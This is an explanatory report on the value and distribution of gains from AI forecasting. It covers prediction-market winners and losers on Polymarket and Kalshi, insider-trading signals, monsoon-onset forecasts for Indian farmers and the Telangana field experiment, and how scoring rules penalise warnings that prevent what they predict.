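Between 2005 and 2011, the race to trade faster between Chicago and New York cut 90 milliseconds from the time a typical gap between two prices lasted. By Posner and Weyl's formula, with the same invented numbers as before, correcting a price 90 milliseconds sooner brings society about $14 for every $1 billion of trading profit, compared with $1.25 for every $1 when the correction comes three months sooner.

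AI forecasters could be on the useful end of that scale. In stock trading, going from 97 milliseconds to 7 helped nobody outside the race. But if one fund spots a failing harvest a month before the official figures, a rival can profit by spotting it two months ahead, which gives food importers another month to order. Competition to forecast earlier can therefore help people outside the race, at least until the extra time comes too early for anyone to act on or the forecasts become too unreliable.

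Better forecasts will still make trading more expensive for some people. In the London data, about two-thirds of the price movement that hurt market makers came from trades outside races, and part of it presumably came from well-informed traders. Market makers widen their quotes to cover losses to these traders, as they do for losses to snipers. But well-informed traders' orders add new information to the price, unlike those of snipers, whose news would have reached it an instant later anyway.

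AI trading could also turn into a speed race. When many funds draw the same forecast from the same public documents, only the quickest gain. This is most likely just after a court publishes a ruling or a statistics office releases a figure. The speed races in London stock trading show that traders can profit from being first even when nobody knows more than anyone else.

Language models are poorly suited to a race like that. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to make a single forecast, and the models in Prediction Arena had to wait at least 15 minutes between decisions. If a system like these left offers open on an exchange between decisions, a simple program that reacts to headlines could snipe them. A firm with good forecasts may therefore have to pay for speed as well, if only to protect its own quotes.

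Waste among AI forecasters could be large, since Jane Street's computing contract alone costs more each year than half the estimated worldwide prize from speed races in shares. But this waste will be harder to measure than waste among high-frequency traders. In London, the losers of each race left failed orders in the exchange's records, but a fund that spends millions on a forecast and finds that the price has already moved may never send an order.

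## Who wins and who loses in prediction markets?

Prediction markets are one of the few places where researchers can see forecasters win money from ordinary people. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which account bought, which sold and at what price. A small fraction of accounts makes most of the profit there, and most accounts lose money. Many of the biggest winners trade automatically, but the ledger doesn't show whether a program relies on an AI forecast, a fast connection or a simple rule.

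### Where the winnings come from

The dollar that a winning contract pays comes from the two traders who bought "Yes" and "No", so one gains exactly what the other loses. Gains and losses still cancel out across all traders if the contracts change hands many times, because each sale only replaces one holder with another. Fees then make the traders' combined profit negative.

Shareholders can all gain if their company grows, as How Gambling Works' *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* points out, whereas a contract on a hurricane produces nothing. A contract can still be worth buying at a loss if it works as insurance. Fortune (2026) reports that officials at both exchanges make this argument, giving the example that people might want to protect their stock market investments against an election result. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) explains that American regulators class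 the contracts as swaps, a type of financial contract, because people can use them this way.

Someone who wants to bet right away usually trades with a market maker, as in the stock market. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a market maker offers to buy "Yes" at 48 cents and sell it at 52. The market maker earns an average of 2 cents on each trade with a customer who knows only those odds. A customer who knows that the event will happen buys at 52 cents and collects $1, which costs the market maker 48 cents, the earnings from 24 ordinary trades. A market maker therefore needs good forecasts or fast reactions to avoid selling to people who know more. An AI forecaster can make money by accepting other people's badly priced offers or by posting well-priced ones.

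### Who takes the profits

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective analysed Polymarket bets on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million, and more than half of all accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. These profits are small compared with the $2.7 billion of trades that Radde (2026) counted on Kalshi and Polymarket in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, though a contract adds to that total each time it changes hands.

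Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, covered all of Polymarket, with 588 million trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits. About 40% of users made a profit, according to an interview with three of the researchers in *Investments & Wealth Review*. The data cover 2.48 million accounts, so the top 1% of profitable accounts is about 10,000. Because some people use several accounts, the profits probably go to even fewer people.

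These figures don't show that the winners are skilled. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026) found in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* that 1% of Polymarket accounts do 79% of the trading. If people bet on coin tosses and 1% of them placed 79% of the bets, that 1% would take most of the winnings and suffer most of the losses. Polymarket fits this pattern in one respect, since its biggest winners and biggest losers both act as market makers.

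Still, people who post offers do better than people who accept them. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly post offers at a chosen price and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept the prices they see. In an earlier version of the study, accounts that only posted offers were nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than accounts that only accepted them, as Edelstein (2026) reports in *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*. The typical user had never posted an offer.

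Buying cheap contracts on unlikely events is another common way to lose. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used Akey and colleagues' data and found that people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost an average of 19 cents per dollar spent. But a few heavily traded events drive that average, and the margin of error includes zero. With every event weighted equally, cheap contracts made a 4% profit. Regular and occasional buyers of cheap contracts lost at about the same rate, so the losses don't come from one especially careless group.

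### Losses on Kalshi

Kalshi doesn't publish which account made each trade, so outsiders know less about who wins there. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, estimates in *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) that ordinary users have lost about $500 million. Any such estimate relies on guesses, based on trades, about which users are ordinary. According to the article, money on Kalshi flows from people who post offers to people who accept them, the opposite of what Akey and colleagues found on Polymarket.

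The Roosevelt Institute argues that ordinary users of prediction markets often lose more than they would in traditional gambling. A *Washington Post* analysis of Polymarket, described by FlowingData (2026), found that users lose money at about the same rate as British online gamblers. Either way, prediction markets don't seem cheaper for bettors, even though customers bet against each other instead of a bookmaker.

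Bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't, as Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* explains. A good AI forecaster might soon lose its account at a bookmaker, while on Polymarket it can keep trading as long as other people accept bad prices.

### What part does AI play?

Preseen is the start-up whose system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. Its founder told Scott Alexander, for the July 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which would mean doubling the money roughly every two weeks. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises, a claim Alexander attributes to FutureSearch. He believes both founders but allows that the second result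 could be luck.

Luck could produce a story like Preseen's. Someone who bets everything on a fair coin flip 16 times in a row has a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning every time and multiplying the original stake by 65,536. If all 2.48 million Polymarket accounts tried this, about 38 would succeed, and journalists would hear about those 38. But Alexander describes AI systems that bet on hundreds of markets a week, and luck is a much weaker explanation for profit from thousands of separate bets. Preseen could settle the matter by publishing its trades. The essay doesn't include them, and both companies have a product to sell.

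When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again, the Preseen founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Theory predicts this, because a forecaster can earn only from prices that are still wrong. Alexander adds that a person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The AI's main advantage may have been that it could search many small markets quickly, rather than that it knew much more about any one of them. Even the full $2 million would be only 0.4% of the Roosevelt Institute's estimate of ordinary users' losses.

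The losses in Prediction Arena don't contradict this account. Zhang and colleagues gave their Kalshi models a fixed list of markets, so those models couldn't search the exchange for neglected ones.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts, all of which had bet at least $2,500 on an unlikely event (a contract costing 35 cents or less). It classed 760 as bots, because they seemed at least partly automated, and 3,278 as "whales", which trade large amounts in many markets. Bots lost an average of 1% and whales lost 2%, yet the Collective's researchers also report that whales and bots took most of the total profit. Both findings can be true if a few very large accounts won a lot while many others lost a little.

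None of this shows which traders are AI forecasters, because the term "bot" covers both a program that reposts the same offer every second and Preseen's system. The *Washington Post* found that many of Polymarket's big winners seemed to be professionals who place thousands or even millions of bets automatically, but firms traded that way long before language models could forecast.

### Telling skill from luck

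*Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds*, by Stephanie, describes how researchers at London Business School and Yale tried to separate skilled accounts from lucky ones, using every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025. For each account, they randomly switched some past purchases to sales and some sales to purchases, and did this 10,000 times. An account is probably skilled if its real profit is higher than in almost all of these random versions.

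Suppose someone makes one bet of $100,000 on an even chance and wins. Half of the random versions also win $100,000, so the win is no evidence of skill. Someone else makes 1,000 separate bets of $100 at even odds, wins 550 and gains $10,000. Only about nine of the 10,000 random versions would do as well, so this smaller profit is much better evidence of skill.

Only 3.14% of the 1.72 million accounts, and 12% of the top earners, passed the test for skill. About 60% of the accounts that the researchers classed as lucky winners lost money on a different sample of events. Skilled traders and market makers together took more than 30% of all gains, so up to 70% may have gone to accounts whose success the researchers couldn't distinguish from luck.

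Accounts that do well one month tend to do slightly better the next, but Akey and colleagues warn that this may come from which accounts are in the sample. For instance, losers who give up drop out of the data, which makes the remaining traders look better. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) adds that picking out the most profitable accounts afterwards doesn't establish that they had expertise beforehand.

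The random test can't reliably identify inside information, so researchers have to look for it in other ways. Traders could pass the test because they have an excellent forecast, have a fast connection or copy better-informed traders. Someone who bets once on a secret would fail it, because one winning bet looks like luck.

### Betting on secrets

If prices were accurate, at most about 35% of bets at 35 cents or less would win. On Polymarket's military and defence markets, 52% of such bets won, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which checked 400,000 settled markets. Prosecutors have indicted a US serviceman over suspected insider trading in such markets. The high win rate doesn't prove that leaks are widespread, because many of the bets concern the same few events, and one surprise attack can make hundreds of unlikely bets win at once.

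The collective also looked for accounts that behave as an insider would. It defines these "orcas" as accounts that bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their large bets on unlikely events. It found 556, of which 152 traded in military markets and had won more than $8 million. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, but this mostly follows from the definition. Anyone who wins three-quarters of their equal bets at 35 cents or less must earn at least 0.75 / 0.35 − 1 = 114% on them. Some accounts will reach 75% by luck, since a person who makes four such bets at a fair price of 35 cents has a 13% chance of winning at least three.

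The timing of the orcas' bets is better evidence. More than half of them made their first large bet on an unlikely event within two days of opening an account, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, orcas bet first, and whales and bots then took the same side. Honest people also open accounts when a war seems near, but the order of the bets is what we would expect if professionals watch the public ledger for signs of a leak.

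Trades like these make prices more accurate, which can cost lives when an enemy learns from the price. The London Business School and Yale team flagged 1,950 accounts that each opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. Each dollar these accounts traded moved the price 7 to 12 times as much as a dollar from a skilled trader. If bots can read such a signal, so can the army that is about to be attacked.

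Insiders don't seem to account for most of the profits, however. The team found that insider activity was too concentrated in separate events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy, and Akey and colleagues concluded that inside information is unlikely to explain the largest winners.

Individual cases are hard to judge even when every trade is public. After the 2026 midterms, the *New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large, profitable bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races. The trader had placed them before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, which raised the question of whether someone had leaked the polls. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, Abrams (2026) traced the money through linked accounts to a wealthy cryptocurrency investor with a long history of similar gambles. The trader may also have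 bet $153,000 on Nebraska on Kalshi about ten minutes after the Nebraska poll came out. The trader kept the bets until election day, whereas someone who knew only about the polls could have sold as soon as the price jumped. Two experts who reviewed the findings saw no strong sign of foul play, though the trades had looked suspicious to people who saw only part of the record.

### What the public gets for the losses

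Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, asked how much of this betting produces information that anyone could use. In an essay in Asterisk (2026), he reports that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is on sport, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% on Polymarket. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that compete with prediction markets, so Schwarz has a commercial reason to criticize the markets, but he has also spent years building them at Google and Metaculus.

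Schwarz started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. He removed types that he considered never useful, then used FutureSearch's own AI tools to sort the rest. This left 6,797 markets that could be useful if they were accurate and had readers, most of which had one of four potential uses.

| Possible use | Markets | Money traded | Where most of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
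| Watching for risks such as wars or bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitics |
| Judging what will become policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few topics, such as a government shutdown |
| Seeing what news means for the economy | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' promises and claims | 184 | $173 million | Files on Jeffrey Epstein (two-thirds) |

Trading in the potentially useful markets is about $466 million a month. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the whole industry traded about $13 billion a month at the end of 2025, so the potentially useful part is under 4%. That part has not grown since late 2024, and the accuracy of these markets has not improved since early 2025. Schwarz found that more trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90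 days, about a quarter of the sample.

People exposed to a war benefit most clearly from reading prediction market odds. Schwarz names energy traders and shipping companies as the main beneficiaries of odds on the 2026 Iran war, and newspapers and broadcasters pass the odds on to many more people. When Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up oil prices, the market's estimated chance of an American recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%. A company without an economist could use this to judge how serious the closure was.

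Other markets are accurate but ignored. Odds on interest rates and inflation mostly repeat forecasts already available from financial markets and professional economists, though they sometimes change sooner. Schwarz thinks the 196 markets on tariffs, with $144 million traded, give businesses new information to act on, but sees little evidence that people affected by policies follow the markets.

The markets that public health experts wanted did worst. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly questions about Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and no hospital system or government agency seems to have adopted them. A week before the Omicron variant reached Germany, traders gave a 3% chance that cases there would pass 35,000, but they did. Traders prefer entertaining bets, so a market can be valuable to society and still be too small to be accurate.

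### Are the losses worth it?

The $500 million that ordinary Kalshi users lost to other traders is a transfer. The social cost is what the winners spend on computers and analysts, what the exchanges spend on running the markets, and the harm to people who lose more than they can afford. Bloomberg counted 100,000 Polymarket accounts that had lost at least $1,000. That money probably matters more to most of the account holders than to the professionals who won it.

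Defenders can reply that bettors are paying for entertainment. Nearly eight in ten users told a survey that they had lost money, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026), so most losers seem to know that they have lost. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that even experienced accounts lose on cheap contracts, which is equally consistent with people enjoying a small chance of a big win and with people never learning. The defence is stronger for someone who bets a few dollars on a match than for someone who expects to make a living from betting.

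Gomez-Cram, one of the London Business School researchers, offers another defence, that about 3% of accounts make prices accurate and everyone else's losses pay them to do it. Without losers, informed traders would have no reason to trade, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Polymarket correctly forecast 78% of outcomes the day before companies announced their earnings, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

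However, the strength of this defence depends on what people are betting on. If losses on Kalshi are divided among subjects in the same proportions as trading, about $450 million of the $500 million paid for accurate odds on sport, and the rest paid for odds on everything else. A correct earnings forecast the day before the announcement gives people the news only a day early, and few managers or lenders can do anything useful with the extra day. The defence is most convincing for wars and tariffs, where people outside the market read the odds in time to reroute a ship or order early.

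Forecasts can be accurate without anyone losing money. Metaculus has produced well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years without letting anyone bet, though Schwarz says institutions have mostly ignored those too. He expects people to ask chatbots instead, because a chatbot can explain its reasoning and answer follow-up questions, and he thinks many would prefer its answer even if it were less accurate than the market's. But today's AI forecasters get some of their accuracy from market prices, which bettors' losses help to pay for. If AI forecasters replaced the markets, they would lose those prices.

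## When do AI forecasts improve decisions?

A forecast improves a decision when it reaches someone who can still act on it, they believe it, and the action is worth taking. In Hirshleifer's corn economy, knowing next year's weather was worthless to the community because nobody could store corn or change what they grew. Real farmers can change what they grow, and in a field experiment in India a good forecast left them with more to eat.

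If any of these conditions fails, the forecast is worth nothing to that person. Suppose 1,000 growers face the frost decision from the first section, and a forecast that is right 80% of the time would save each of them $6.40 a night. If 600 of them get it before dusk and half of those believe it, 300 growers save a total of $1,920. Making the forecast perfect would raise that to $4,200. Delivering the imperfect forecast to all 1,000 growers and convincing them would raise it to $6,400. *Five Lessons for Closing the Last Mile* (Baylis, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that in food and farming, better accuracy alone doesn't necessarily bring better decisions, or the trust people need before they act.

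### What farmers do with a monsoon date

Most of India gets the bulk of its yearly rain from the summer monsoon, and farmers have to choose crops, buy seed and prepare land before they know when it will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimate from district records that rains arriving three weeks late cut rice yields by 2% to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2% to 8.6%, even if total rainfall is the same. The India Meteorological Department has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip, but that date has almost no correlation with when the rains start anywhere else.

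In 2022 the researchers tested a better forecast in Telangana, a state in south-central India. They randomly assigned 100 villages to receive an offer of the forecast, 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive neither, and surveyed at least five farmers in each. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses a statistical method rather than one of the newer AI weather models. It predicted, about 40 days ahead, when the local rains would arrive. A well-known agricultural institute helped deliver it, and farmers were told that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten.

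That year's forecast correctly predicted that the monsoon would arrive around its average date. An average date is good news for a farmer who expected late rains and bad news for one who expected early rains, so the forecast should affect their decisions in opposite ways.

| What the farmer had expected | Change in farm investment | Change in share running another business |
|---|---|---|
| Early rains | −0.08 (p = 0.256) | +43% (p = 0.155) |
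| Average rains | No effect | – |
| Late rains | +0.31 (p = 0.001) | −36% (p = 0.222) |

The changes are relative to farmers with the same expectations who got no forecast. The investment column is in standard deviations, a measure of how much farmers typically differ from one another. Some of the individual changes could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in investment between the farmers who had expected early rains and those who had expected late rains (p < 0.001).

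Farmers in the forecast villages also ate 7% more food per person (p = 0.040), and an index of their overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). Both results are barely significant at the 5% level, and they come from one season in which the forecast was right. A wrong forecast would presumably have hurt farmers who followed it.

Farmers who had expected late rains spent more and harvested more, but they didn't earn more from farming. Floods hit many of the villages in early July, and when the researchers leave out the flooded farmers, profits look closer to what they expected. The 2024 version of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues), found that farmers who got bad news cut their cultivated land by 22% and made less from farming, but halved their debts. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024) estimates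 that their net savings rose by $560 per farmer.

### Why profits can be the wrong test

A forecast can help farmers and still lower their profits. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely and buys drought-tolerant seed, which yields less on average. If the rains turn out well, the farmer earns less than a neighbour who ignored the warning, but buying the seed was still sensible because it protected against drought, as insurance protects against fire.

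One proposal is to judge forecasts by whether people change their decisions. This follows from the value-of-information formula, in which a forecast that changes no action is worth zero, and from Blackwell's theorem. Floods, pests and prices also affect a harvest but not the decision to plant it, so a small study can measure decisions more precisely than harvests. This test works only if farmers understand the forecast correctly, because a misleading forecast also changes decisions.

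The forecast lowered farm profits for Telangana farmers who had expected early rains. But it kept them from overinvesting in a season that was going to be worse than they thought, and some put the effort into another business. Whether they seem to have benefited depends on whether we judge the forecast by their farm profits or their decisions.

The forecast and the insurance could also interfere with each other. The experiment avoided this by giving each village only one of them. In a real market, an insurer would have to sell cover against a late monsoon before the forecast came out, just as Ana and Ben had to sign before theirs.

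### What AI added in 2025

Recent AI weather models learn from decades of weather records. They match or beat the best physics-based models with a fraction of the computing power, and many are free to use. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compares six of them on how well they predict when continuous rain starts in each part of India, a date most public forecasts had left out.

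The comparison needed a fair estimate of what farmers already know. A common baseline is the historical record. It gives an area around 18° north a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer whose field is still dry on 26 June can rule out the years in which the rains had already come. After that correction, Aitken and colleagues put the chance at 42%. The two figures imply that the rains had not started by 26 June in about a fifth of past years. A forecast of 30% would look like a great improvement on 9%, but it would mislead a farmer who already had good reason to expect a 42% chance.

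By this stricter standard, AI alone wasn't good enough. Google's NGCM, one of the better models, was overconfident before the researchers corrected its probabilities, and even afterwards it did worse than the corrected historical record on some measures at longer range. The researchers then blended NGCM, the European weather centre's AIFS and the historical record, shifting weight from the AI models to the historical record as the forecast extended from a week to a month ahead.

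The blend also needs historical rainfall data because of what farmers mean by the start of the monsoon. A burst of rain followed by a long dry spell can kill seedlings, so the researchers count a wet spell as the start only if no long dry spell follows. To predict that start 30 days ahead, a model would have to forecast rainfall 60 days ahead, which no current AI model does well. Instead, the blend gives more weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when long dry spells usually haven't followed wet ones.

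From 2000 to 2024, the blended forecast's Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than that of the corrected historical record. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but was still positive at four weeks. This is a modest advantage over a well-informed farmer. It is probably larger over real farmers, since some in Telangana expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others did.

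In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states by text message. The monsoon stalled on its way north that year, and the forecasts correctly predicted the dry period. The messages gave probabilities because the ministry can't know what each farmer should do. If there is a 30% chance that early rain will stop again, a family that lives on its crop may want to wait, while a family with a salary may prefer to plant.

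According to India's Press Information Bureau, 31% to 52% of the farmers surveyed said they changed their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that government call centres surveyed the farmers by phone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. This is much weaker evidence than the Telangana experiment, because nobody knows how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway in an unusual season, and people may tell a government caller that a government service was useful. But if even a tenth of recipients changed a decision for the better, that would be 3.8 million farms.

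PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the eastern state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 areas got the forecast by text and recorded phone call, and farmers in 61 others got it only by text. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people in each group. The comparison can show whether adding calls works better than texts alone, which matters where many people can't read easily. Because both groups received the forecast, the study can't show what it is worth compared with no forecast.

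### The 2026 season

In 2026 the IMD launched its own AI forecast of when the monsoon will reach each block (a subdivision of a district). It comes out every Wednesday, covers up to four weeks ahead and has an error margin of around four days, according to Outlook Business.

On 15 May, the IMD's older forecast for Kerala predicted that the monsoon would arrive on 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). It arrived about five days after the end of the forecast's four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). This error isn't evidence about the accuracy of the block forecasts, which use different methods for different places. But a farmer who hears that the weather service got the monsoon wrong may not distinguish between the two, and may trust both less.

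Saha and colleagues also describe what stops farmers from acting on a forecast they believe. Many have little irrigation and poor local advice, so they can hardly sow before the rain comes, and late rain leaves them little time to sow. A forecast is useful to them if it arrives before they buy seed, while they can still choose a crop that matures faster. Once they have paid for slow-growing rice, a forecast mostly just lets them anticipate a loss.

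The government could act on a larger scale. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) reports that officials rushed to update ten-year-old contingency plans when the IMD forecast a weak monsoon and a 60% chance of deficient rainfall. The plans cover crops, irrigation and imports, and give priority to 150 to 200 vulnerable districts.

### Who ends up with the gain?

Farmers who use a forecast don't necessarily keep the value it creates. In 1963 the economist Lester Lave showed this for raisin growers, who dry their grapes outdoors and can lose them to rain. Better forecasts would save more raisins, but if buyers buy only slightly more when the price drops, growers as a group could earn less from the larger crop.

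Suppose growers normally sell 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne, for $100,000. With a good rain forecast they save another 10 tonnes, and the price has to fall to $800 for all of them to sell. The growers take in $88,000, so they are $12,000 worse off. Buyers save $200 on each of the first 100 tonnes and gain about $1,000 on the extra ten, or $21,000 in total. Together, growers and buyers are $9,000 better off.

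No grower can avoid this by ignoring the forecast. A grower who usually sells a tonne would make $1,100 as the only one using the forecast. If everyone uses it, that grower makes $880, but would make only $800 as the only one not using it. The growers are in the same position as the firms in the speed race, except that here ordinary people gain because raisins get cheaper.

The growers' association would rationally refuse to pay for this forecast, even though it is worth $9,000 to the community. A trader, by contrast, will pay for forecasts worth nothing to the community. This difference in incentives is one reason governments pay for weather services.

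The villages in Telangana were far too few to affect the price of rice or cotton, but a forecast for 38 million farmers could change crop prices, especially for crops sold locally. Some of the effects would cancel out in an average year, because farmers who had expected early rains would plant less and those who had expected late rains would plant more. Many smallholders also buy food, so when prices fall, they would save on food part of what they lose on sales. Burlig and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Rosenzweig and Udry that an accurate long-range monsoon forecast could be worth tens of billions of rupees to India (10 billion rupees is a little over $100 million), but that total doesn't show how farmers and buyers would split the gains.

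### The same forecast in a trader's hands

A company that buys or trades crops can use the forecast too. ClimateAi, which sells weather forecasts to food companies, lists several uses in *Long range weather forecasts*: buying commodities before prices rise, adjusting planting schedules, moving purchases to less risky regions, and planning stocks ahead of a disruption. This is a seller's description of its product, but it shows how one forecast can produce both kinds of gain. Changing a planting schedule saves crops, while buying early takes money from whoever sold too cheaply, unless the buyer also stores the goods.

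Storage would have changed the result in Hirshleifer's corn economy. If everyone learned that next year would be bad, each person would store 10 of this year's 100 units and eat 90 in both years, instead of 100 and then 80. The change would be worth as much to them as having about 0.6% more corn in both years. But someone who learned it privately wouldn't store anything, because before the news affects prices, one unit of corn buys two claims that each pay a unit in a bad year, while a stored unit provides only one.

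The private trader's purchases lead other people to store wheat only if those purchases raise the price of wheat for future delivery. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne today, a contract for delivery in six months costs $205, and storing a tonne for six months costs $10, so nobody gains by storing more. An AI forecaster predicts a drought that would push the price to $260, and traders who believe it buy contracts until the contract price reaches $235. A merchant with a warehouse can now buy wheat at $200, store it for $10 and sell it ahead at $235. Merchants keep doing this until the gap between the two prices is $10, say at $215 today and $225 in six months.

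If people store 1,000 tonnes of wheat until after the drought, the first tonne gains the community $50, because it is worth $260 then instead of $200 now and costs $10 to store. The gain per tonne falls to zero by the last one, so the total is about $25,000. A trader who bought contracts for 5,000 tonnes at $205 makes $20 a tonne, or $100,000, from the people who sold them. The social gain depends on how much wheat is stored, while the trader's profit depends on how many contracts other people sold at the old price, so a fund could double its profit by doubling its bet without any more wheat being stored.

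Timing matters more for commodities than for shares, because wheat that people have already eaten can't be stored. A forecast six months before a shortage leaves time to save some of the crop or plant more elsewhere. A week before, merchants can do little except raise prices. Electricity is harder to store, so a forecast usually has to arrive before a power station needs to start. If traders foresee in the morning that the evening will be windless and push up the evening price, a slow gas plant has a reason to be running by then. If they foresee it only an hour ahead, only plants that start quickly can respond, and the rest of the traders' profit is a transfer from other people.

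How much real trades change storage is hard to measure. Researchers can give a forecast to half the villages in a district, but not to half of a market where everyone pays the same price. Company accounts don't isolate the effect either, since a firm's trading revenue covers all of its bets, not just those on weather. Roll found that futures prices could improve on conventional weather forecasts. This shows that traders put some weather information into prices, but not that any merchant or grower used it.

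### Do decision makers use forecasts at all?

Outside farming, critics doubt that forecasts change much. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an April 2026 essay by a former top-ranked forecaster on the play-money market Manifold, is aimed at the charitable funders who have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, tournaments and research. The essay argues that money spent on mosquito nets has measurably saved lives, while nobody can point to an important decision that forecasting demonstrably improved. It compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, as a tool whose fans look for problems it might solve. It also argues that if forecasts were useful, organisations would pay for teams of forecasters instead of more platforms.

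Readers offered counterexamples, including a case where someone had used market odds on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue. The author found this interesting but not persuasive. Years earlier, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* had made a similar complaint about the lack of visible results, but said AI forecasters might change this because their time is plentiful.

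The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, gave the fullest reply in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. The institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but can't publish most of the details. In one public example, a forecasting tournament helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better tests of AI systems. The chief executive compares forecasting to research such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are real but too widely spread to measure. The chief executive also concedes that forecasts often don't fit the choices officials face.

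A critic who asks for evidence can't check confidential influence, and the institute depends on the funding in dispute. Better evidence comes from Telangana, where villages chosen by lottery to receive a forecast made different decisions from villages that weren't. So forecasts can change decisions, and the critic's complaint is better aimed at the questions forecasters choose, since few people have plans that depend on whether a market closes at 53% or 57%. The essay recommends starting with a problem and then looking for the tool, as the Telangana programme did. Its researchers chose forecasts of when the local rains would start because earlier work had shown that farmers change their plans when they know this.

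AI could help fit forecasts to the decisions officials face. The institute's chief executive expects it to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, so that an official could ask the exact question they need answered, add confidential documents, and get the reasoning as well as the number. An official could also ask how the answer changes under each of a dozen policies, which would be tedious for a human panel. But making forecasts cheaper doesn't make anyone trust them or give a minister the money or votes to act.

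### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act on a warning, they may make it look wrong. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore 2026) gives the example of a teacher who tells a student to expect to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes. The warning was correct when the teacher gave it, but the next student may not believe the teacher. Similarly, when a ship's captain takes a long route around icebergs, the passengers see only that the ship is late. If people judge forecasters by whether their predictions come true, the forecaster who prevents the most harm can have the worst record.

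Scoring rules have the same flaw. Suppose a disease outbreak has a 60% chance if nobody acts, and people take precautions that cut this chance by five percentage points for every ten points in the published forecast.

| The forecaster publishes | Chance of an outbreak after people react | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but records 60% in private | 60% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
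| 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts, and publishing that forecast halves the risk. A forecaster who keeps the 60% forecast private gets a better score than one who publishes it. A forecaster who wants to publish and still score well would choose a number near 40%, because people's reaction to that forecast would bring the risk down to about 40%. But that number would mislead anyone who wants to know the risk of doing nothing. Publishing 100% would prevent the most outbreaks, but it would get a terrible score and waste money on precautions. It would also soon stop working, because people would notice that the predicted outbreaks weren't happening.

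Bets have the same flaw, as with the trader who lost money because the falling share price led managers to cancel a bad project. So far this matters little for AI forecasters, because the forecasts scored on leaderboards rarely affect the events they predict, such as elections. It would matter more if officials began to act on these systems' warnings while developers still chose or trained the systems by their scores.

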